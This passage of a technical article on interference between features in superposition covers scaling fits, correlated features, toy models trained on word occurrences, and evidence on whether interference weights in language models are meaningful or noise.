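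They then measured the loss of models from four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as C/d^γ plus a constant, using the same C and γ for all models and a separate constant for each combination of family and text collection. The fitted γ was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred a γ of 0.88 ± 0.06.

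These values are close to 1, but the ideal solution would give different ones. For α = 1, 50,000 features and widths from 768 to 8,192, the interference bound falls with an exponent of about 1.6, and the one-feature estimate with an exponent of about 1.2. If interference between tokens determines the loss, then language models, like the trained toy models, don't divide their dimensions ideally.

The fit can't establish that interference is the cause. Wider models are usually deeper as well, and a single exponent combines both effects. When Liu and colleagues gave depth its own term, the exponents became 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. Shi and colleagues add that the measurements concern the final matrix and don't identify what limits the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the feature statistics change.

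Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent for width is fixed at 1 in current language models, while feature frequencies mainly change the coefficient. Fits with fixed exponents agreed well with the losses of Pythia and Chinchilla models, though they call the evidence on width from Pythia less conclusive because its models cover a limited range of sizes. The interference bound supports their claim for flat frequency distributions, where the frequencies affect only the factor K², but it allows the loss to fall faster than 1/d for steeper ones. A fixed exponent of 1 would then be a consequence of how networks train, and a training method that gave the most frequent features their own dimensions could make the loss fall faster.

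## Correlated features and the weights of language models

The results so far assume that features are active independently of one another, but words in a text are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. Such correlations affect which features should lie close together, while unequal frequencies affect how much room each feature should get.

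Independence is a separate assumption from permutation symmetry. If every pair of features has the same positive correlation, relabelling the features still leaves the data unchanged, but the three-number loss formula no longer holds.

### What independence contributed

The interference at output i is a weighted sum of the other features, so its variance is

σ_i² = (1/a²) [Σ W_ij² v_j + Σ W_ij W_ik Cov(x_j, x_k)].

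The first sum runs over every j except i, and the second over all ordered pairs of different j and k, neither equal to i. If the features are independent, every covariance is zero. If they are not, there are about n cross terms for each squared term, so even weak correlations can matter.

Independence between features also made the interference at output i independent of feature i. If other features tend to be active along with feature i, the distribution of the interference depends on whether feature i is active.

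A Persian rug shows both effects. Suppose that every pair of features has correlation ρ. The interference variance at each output is then v times

(1 − ρ) × (sum of squared off-diagonal entries) + ρ × (sum of off-diagonal entries)².

The sum of squares is always 1/r − 1. The plain sum is 1/r − 1 if S contains column 0 and −1 if it doesn't. This difference doesn't affect the variance when features are independent, but with r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 16.2v with column 0 and 8.2v without it.

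Yet the rug with column 0 makes the better linear network. Scaled down to a diagonal of r, it has a loss of 0.81v per feature, compared with 0.91v for the other rug. The interference from the rug with column 0 tends to rise when feature i is active, which pushes the output in the right direction. So with correlated features, a smaller σ no longer implies a smaller loss.

If the interference is still roughly Gaussian in both states, five numbers replace the three: a, b, a separate σ for active and inactive features, and the gap δ between the mean interference in the two states. The on-loss becomes

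E[(u − ReLU(a(u + δ + ν) + b))²].

A positive gap makes up for the threshold. In the running example with p = 0.01 and σ = 0.17, the best network has a threshold of 0.38 and a loss of 0.00097. With a gap of 0.38 and the same σ in both states, a network with a = 1 and the same threshold would have a loss of about 0.00034.

Such a gap doesn't require large weights. A typical off-diagonal entry in that example is about 0.03 in size. Suppose 50 features are each active half the time that feature i is, with mean strength ½, and their entries in row i are all +0.03. The gap is then 50 × 0.03 × ½ × ½ = 0.375. The sum of squares and Λ are the same as if these entries had random signs. Giving the entries the same sign helps only if the 50 features are rarely active together without feature i, since they would otherwise produce a false signal.

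### Three features at different angles

A small example shows how the best angle depends on the correlation and the width. Features A, B and C are each on (1) with probability p = 0.01 and otherwise off (0). C is independent of the other two, but A and B are on together with probability q = 0.005, so when either is on, the other is also on half the time.

With two hidden dimensions, we can put two of the features opposite each other and the third at right angles to both. The opposite features cancel when both are on, which gives an error of 1 at each of their outputs. If A is opposite C, this happens with probability p² and the total loss is 2p². If A is opposite B, it happens with probability q and the loss is about 2q. If A and B were independent, q would equal p² and the two layouts would be equally good.

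With one hidden dimension, features can't be at right angles to each other. One option is to give A and B the same direction and put C opposite them. The best readout for both A and B is half the hidden number. When both are on, the hidden number is 2 and both outputs are correct. When only one is on, both outputs are ½, for a total squared error of ½. Exactly one is on with probability 2(p − q), so the loss is about p − q. The alternative is to put A opposite B and give C the same direction as A, which confuses A with C and makes A and B cancel.

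| Hidden dimensions | Angle between A and B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 180° | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0° | 0.005 |
| 1 | 180° | 0.017 |

The correlated features A and B should be perpendicular in two dimensions and share a direction in one. Sharing a direction gives half the loss of ignoring one of them (about 0.010). B then leaks into A's output, which adds error when only B is on but raises A's output from ½ to the correct value when both are on.

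### Words as features

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (March 2026) trains the tied-weight toy model on word occurrences in real text. Each input represents 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It has one coordinate for each of the 10,000 most frequent words other than function words such as prepositions. A coordinate is 1 if its word occurs in the passage and 0 otherwise. The features are therefore known in advance, as in the original toy model, but their frequencies and correlations come from language.

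The researchers' main claim is that interference can be constructive. In the extreme case, the data, after subtraction of the mean, lie entirely in a d-dimensional subspace, and the projection P onto this subspace returns every input unchanged. Feature i contributes only P_ii x_i to its own output, so interference from the other features supplies the remaining (1 − P_ii)x_i. If every diagonal entry of P is r = 0.1, the interference variance in the units used here is (1/r − 1)²v = 81v, nine times the minimum for independent features, yet the loss is zero.

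Real text is only approximately low-dimensional, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU to filter out. The researchers expect constructive interference to matter most when the hidden layer is narrow or training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. Filtering requires a direction of length about 1 for every represented feature, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of represented features. The squared lengths for a projection add up to d, the width of the hidden layer, which is far smaller than the number of features in a narrow network.

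The experiments are consistent with this. In the 12-feature experiment, the correlations form a circle, and networks too narrow for antipodal pairs learned the same circle as a linear network. In the word data, directions clustered by meaning at 200 dimensions and less clearly at 800, but weight decay restored the clusters.

The output for the word "Beatles" illustrates the mechanism. The network barely reconstructs the word when it is the only one in the input, but explains more than half of its variance over real passages. Context improves the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation passages that contain the word. Because of the gap δ, related words raise its output, and the negative bias and ReLU suppress that output when the related words occur without "Beatles".

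Most words still require filtering. At 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, where a word counts as recovered if the decoder explains half its variance. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

The researchers have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates. A list of words is also much simpler than the hidden state of a language model, though they found the same clusters, and a circle of months, in a small transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far. Circles can also form when the inputs are uncorrelated. Networks that learn modular addition, for example, arrange numbers in a circle because they compute with sines and cosines.

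### Correlations on a sparse graph

Cowsik and colleagues expect some correlated data to remain simple enough for an analytic solution. They suggest data whose correlations form a sparse graph, in which each feature is a node and lines connect correlated features.

Part of this case follows from the variance formula. Suppose that each feature is correlated with at most K others, with K fixed as n grows, and that we randomly assign the features to the labels of a random rug. At most about nK of the cross terms in each row are nonzero, and their signs are nearly random. With correlation ρ, their sum is typically about ρ√(2K/n) times the sum of the squared terms, and this ratio tends to zero. The gap δ also tends to zero, because it comes from at most K overlaps, each of order 1/√d. The random rug should therefore have the same limiting loss as with independent features. It is still unknown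 how much better a network could do by placing correlated features deliberately.

That problem still seems to be unsolved. The September 2026 theory of Guo and colleagues assumes that activations are independent and that the interference at a feature doesn't depend on that feature.

An appendix to the informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes an experiment with a simple correlation structure. It uses two sets of 100 features, and each input activates two random features from one set and none from the other. In the trained network, overlaps between sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. These negative overlaps are harmless under the formula for interference because features from different sets are never active together. They therefore never weaken an active output, and the ReLU removes their effect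 on inactive ones.

### Interference weights

The note mainly concerns a problem that overlapping features cause for anyone reading a network's weights. Even if a researcher knows all the features, the connection from one feature to another passes through layers where features overlap. The effective connection, which Olah and colleagues call a virtual weight, therefore combines what the network has learned to compute with a by-product of the overlap, which they call an interference weight. In the toy model, the matrix of virtual weights is the overall matrix W. Ideally W would be the identity, so when the features are independent, all its off-diagonal entries are interference weights.

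Two networks were trained from different random seeds, each with 100 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.02. The diagonal entries were clearly positive in both. The off-diagonal entries of one network were unrelated to those of the other, as the symmetric solution suggests, since training can arrive at any of many equally good matrices. These networks were deliberately undertrained, and with longer training the off-diagonal entries became more structured but still didn't agree fully between the two.

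This example is easy because the real weights are large and the interference weights are small. To make it harder, Olah and colleagues trained a network to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix arranged in blocks and v is a constant. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in a language model studied earlier at Anthropic. When the sizes overlap, a histogram of the weights can't separate the two kinds.

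A more principled test is to set one virtual weight to zero and measure how much the loss rises. This takes too much computation to do for every pair of features in a large model, so Olah and colleagues compared substitutes that need less, such as a weight's size and its average effect on the output. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary experiments and to have low confidence in every claim.

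Testing weights one at a time also misses joint effects. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a learned method to rank weights by importance in a 128 by 128 matrix of virtual weights from the same line of work. Keeping only the top-ranked weights and setting the rest to zero gave a lower loss than the full matrix. Much of the interference in this toy network is therefore noise, in the sense that removing it improves the output. The network could not implement the pruned matrix, because setting entries to zero generally raises the matrix's rank above the number of hidden dimensions.

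### Interference that different models share

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal in the Noise* that some of the interference in language models is consistent from model to model. If it were an accident of initialisation, it should differ. They took features from existing sparse autoencoders for two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, and measured interference as the cosine of the angle between two feature directions. They measured similarity of meaning separately, by comparing written descriptions of the features.

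Most of the overlaps are small. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5 per cent are below 0.1, but the remaining share is far larger than random directions would produce. In that layer's 512 dimensions, only one or two per cent of random pairs would exceed 0.1 and practically none would exceed 0.4.

In one experiment, Gong and colleagues added the direction of one feature to the model's activations and measured whether the predicted next word shifted towards a different, unrelated feature. It did, and the shift was stronger for pairs with more interference. This result is consistent with the noise account, because any readout along one direction picks up what lies along an overlapping one, whether or not the overlap serves a purpose.

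The agreement between models is harder to explain as noise. Gong and colleagues collected 459,229 pairs of features that overlap by more than 0.4, have unrelated descriptions and have a counterpart in the other small model. They used two language models to look for a less obvious link between the features in each pair, such as a shared topic, and at least one model found a link in 27.7 per cent of the pairs. In another test, one of the language models compared 3,800 high-interference pairs with low-interference pairs that were equally similar in meaning. It rated the high-interference pair as more related 64.3 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. So some of the interference follows relations that the descriptions miss.

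Gong and colleagues then used the shared patterns to influence larger models. They placed words linked to an interfering feature before a prompt and checked whether words of a target type, such as locations, entered the 30 most likely next words.

| Target and model | High-interference words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Locations, Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Science, Llama-3.1-70B | 48.2% | 42.2% |
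| Numbers, Gemma-2-9B | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Colours, Llama-3.1-70B | 19.1% | 18.4% |

Across eight types of target and three larger models, high-interference words did significantly better than random words in 15 of 24 cases, but never by more than six percentage points. For colours, they made no significant difference in any of the three models. In Pythia-70M, the source of half the patterns, they did worse than random words for four of the eight types. The patterns therefore have some predictive value for other models, but less than the abstract's phrase "transfer reliably" suggests.

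Steering with gradients had larger effects. After tuning the strength, Gong and colleagues brought target words into the top ten over 95 per cent of the time for some types. But in the small models, the method's effect hardly depended on how much the features interfered, so we can learn little about interference from it.

The features themselves are also uncertain. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders give different features under different settings. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that, on several common tests, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones.

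Correlations in the data are a likely reason for any agreement between models. In the symmetric case many matrices are equally good, but correlations make some better than others, so different networks may settle on similar ones. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found evidence of this in small classifiers, where correlations in the inputs constrained the arrangement of features. As the arrangements in separately trained networks became more similar, the share of misleading inputs designed for one network that also fooled another rose from 5 to 98 per cent.

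Gong and colleagues conclude on their conference slide that superposition in language models "is NOT random". Even if so, interference can still act as noise. The Persian rug, for example, is not random, but its pattern does not affect the loss when features are independent. Refuting the noise account would require showing that a model's loss depends on the pattern. The word experiments show this for a toy model, but Gong and colleagues did not test it in language models.

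### When to read individual weights

Cowsik and colleagues suggest that their solution may help with "knowing when not to analyze individual weights". In a large symmetric network, changing one typical off-diagonal weight hardly affects the interference, so there is nothing to learn from such a weight about how the network achieves its loss. The advice concerns only off-diagonal weights of this kind, and it depends on four conditions:

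- Many features contribute to the interference at each output, and none dominates.
- The interference has nearly the same distribution whether or not the output's own feature is active.
- The next step reads each feature through a single weighted sum and a simple function such as a ReLU.
- The question concerns the average error on ordinary inputs.

In the running example with n = 8,192, about 82 features are active in a typical input, and their contributions to any one output largely cancel. Someone who knew the signs of the weights could instead choose 82 features whose contributions to one output are all positive. At average strength ½ and overlap 0.03, these would add up to about 1.2, or seven standard deviations of the ordinary interference. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to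 make a network fail. Individual weights are worth examining when studying such examples, even if they are noise on average.

A researcher with a good set of features for a language model could check the first two conditions with a few measurements.

- **Row statistics:** Calculate Σ W_ij² v_j for each output and compare outputs whose features are about equally frequent. The symmetric solution predicts similar values.
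- **Dominance:** Find the largest single term in each sum, as a share of the total. It is 1 for separate antipodal pairs and close to zero in a large symmetric network.
- **Co-occurrence:** Record the actual interference on real text. Compare its variance with Σ W_ij² v_j/a², and its mean when feature i is active with its mean when it isn't. Independent features would show no difference in either comparison, apart from sampling error.
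- **Shuffling:** Take the value of each feature from a different passage, which preserves the frequencies but destroys the correlations. If the error at the outputs changes appreciably, the network's performance depends on which features occur together.

Neither Gong and colleagues nor Olah and colleagues report the co-occurrence and shuffling tests for a language model, so how far the advice applies there is unknown. Most overlaps are small, which supports the advice, as do the toy networks whose interference weights differ between seeds or can be removed with a net benefit. However, the overlaps above 0.4 are too large to average out, and in the word experiments the network uses interference from related words to reconstruct its input. Size alone also can't determine which weights to skip, because a small weight may be a real connection, as in Olah and colleagues' second toy model.

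Even when features are correlated, a small weight may not be meaningful on its own. In the earlier example with 50 related features, each weight adds less than 0.01 to a gap of 0.375, so flipping the sign of one would hardly change the gap, while flipping all 50 would reverse it. When no single term dominates but the shuffling test shows a large effect, it makes sense to interpret the combined weight from a group of features that occur together. A single weight is worth interpreting if it accounts for a large share of its row's interference or if removing it raises the loss noticeably.
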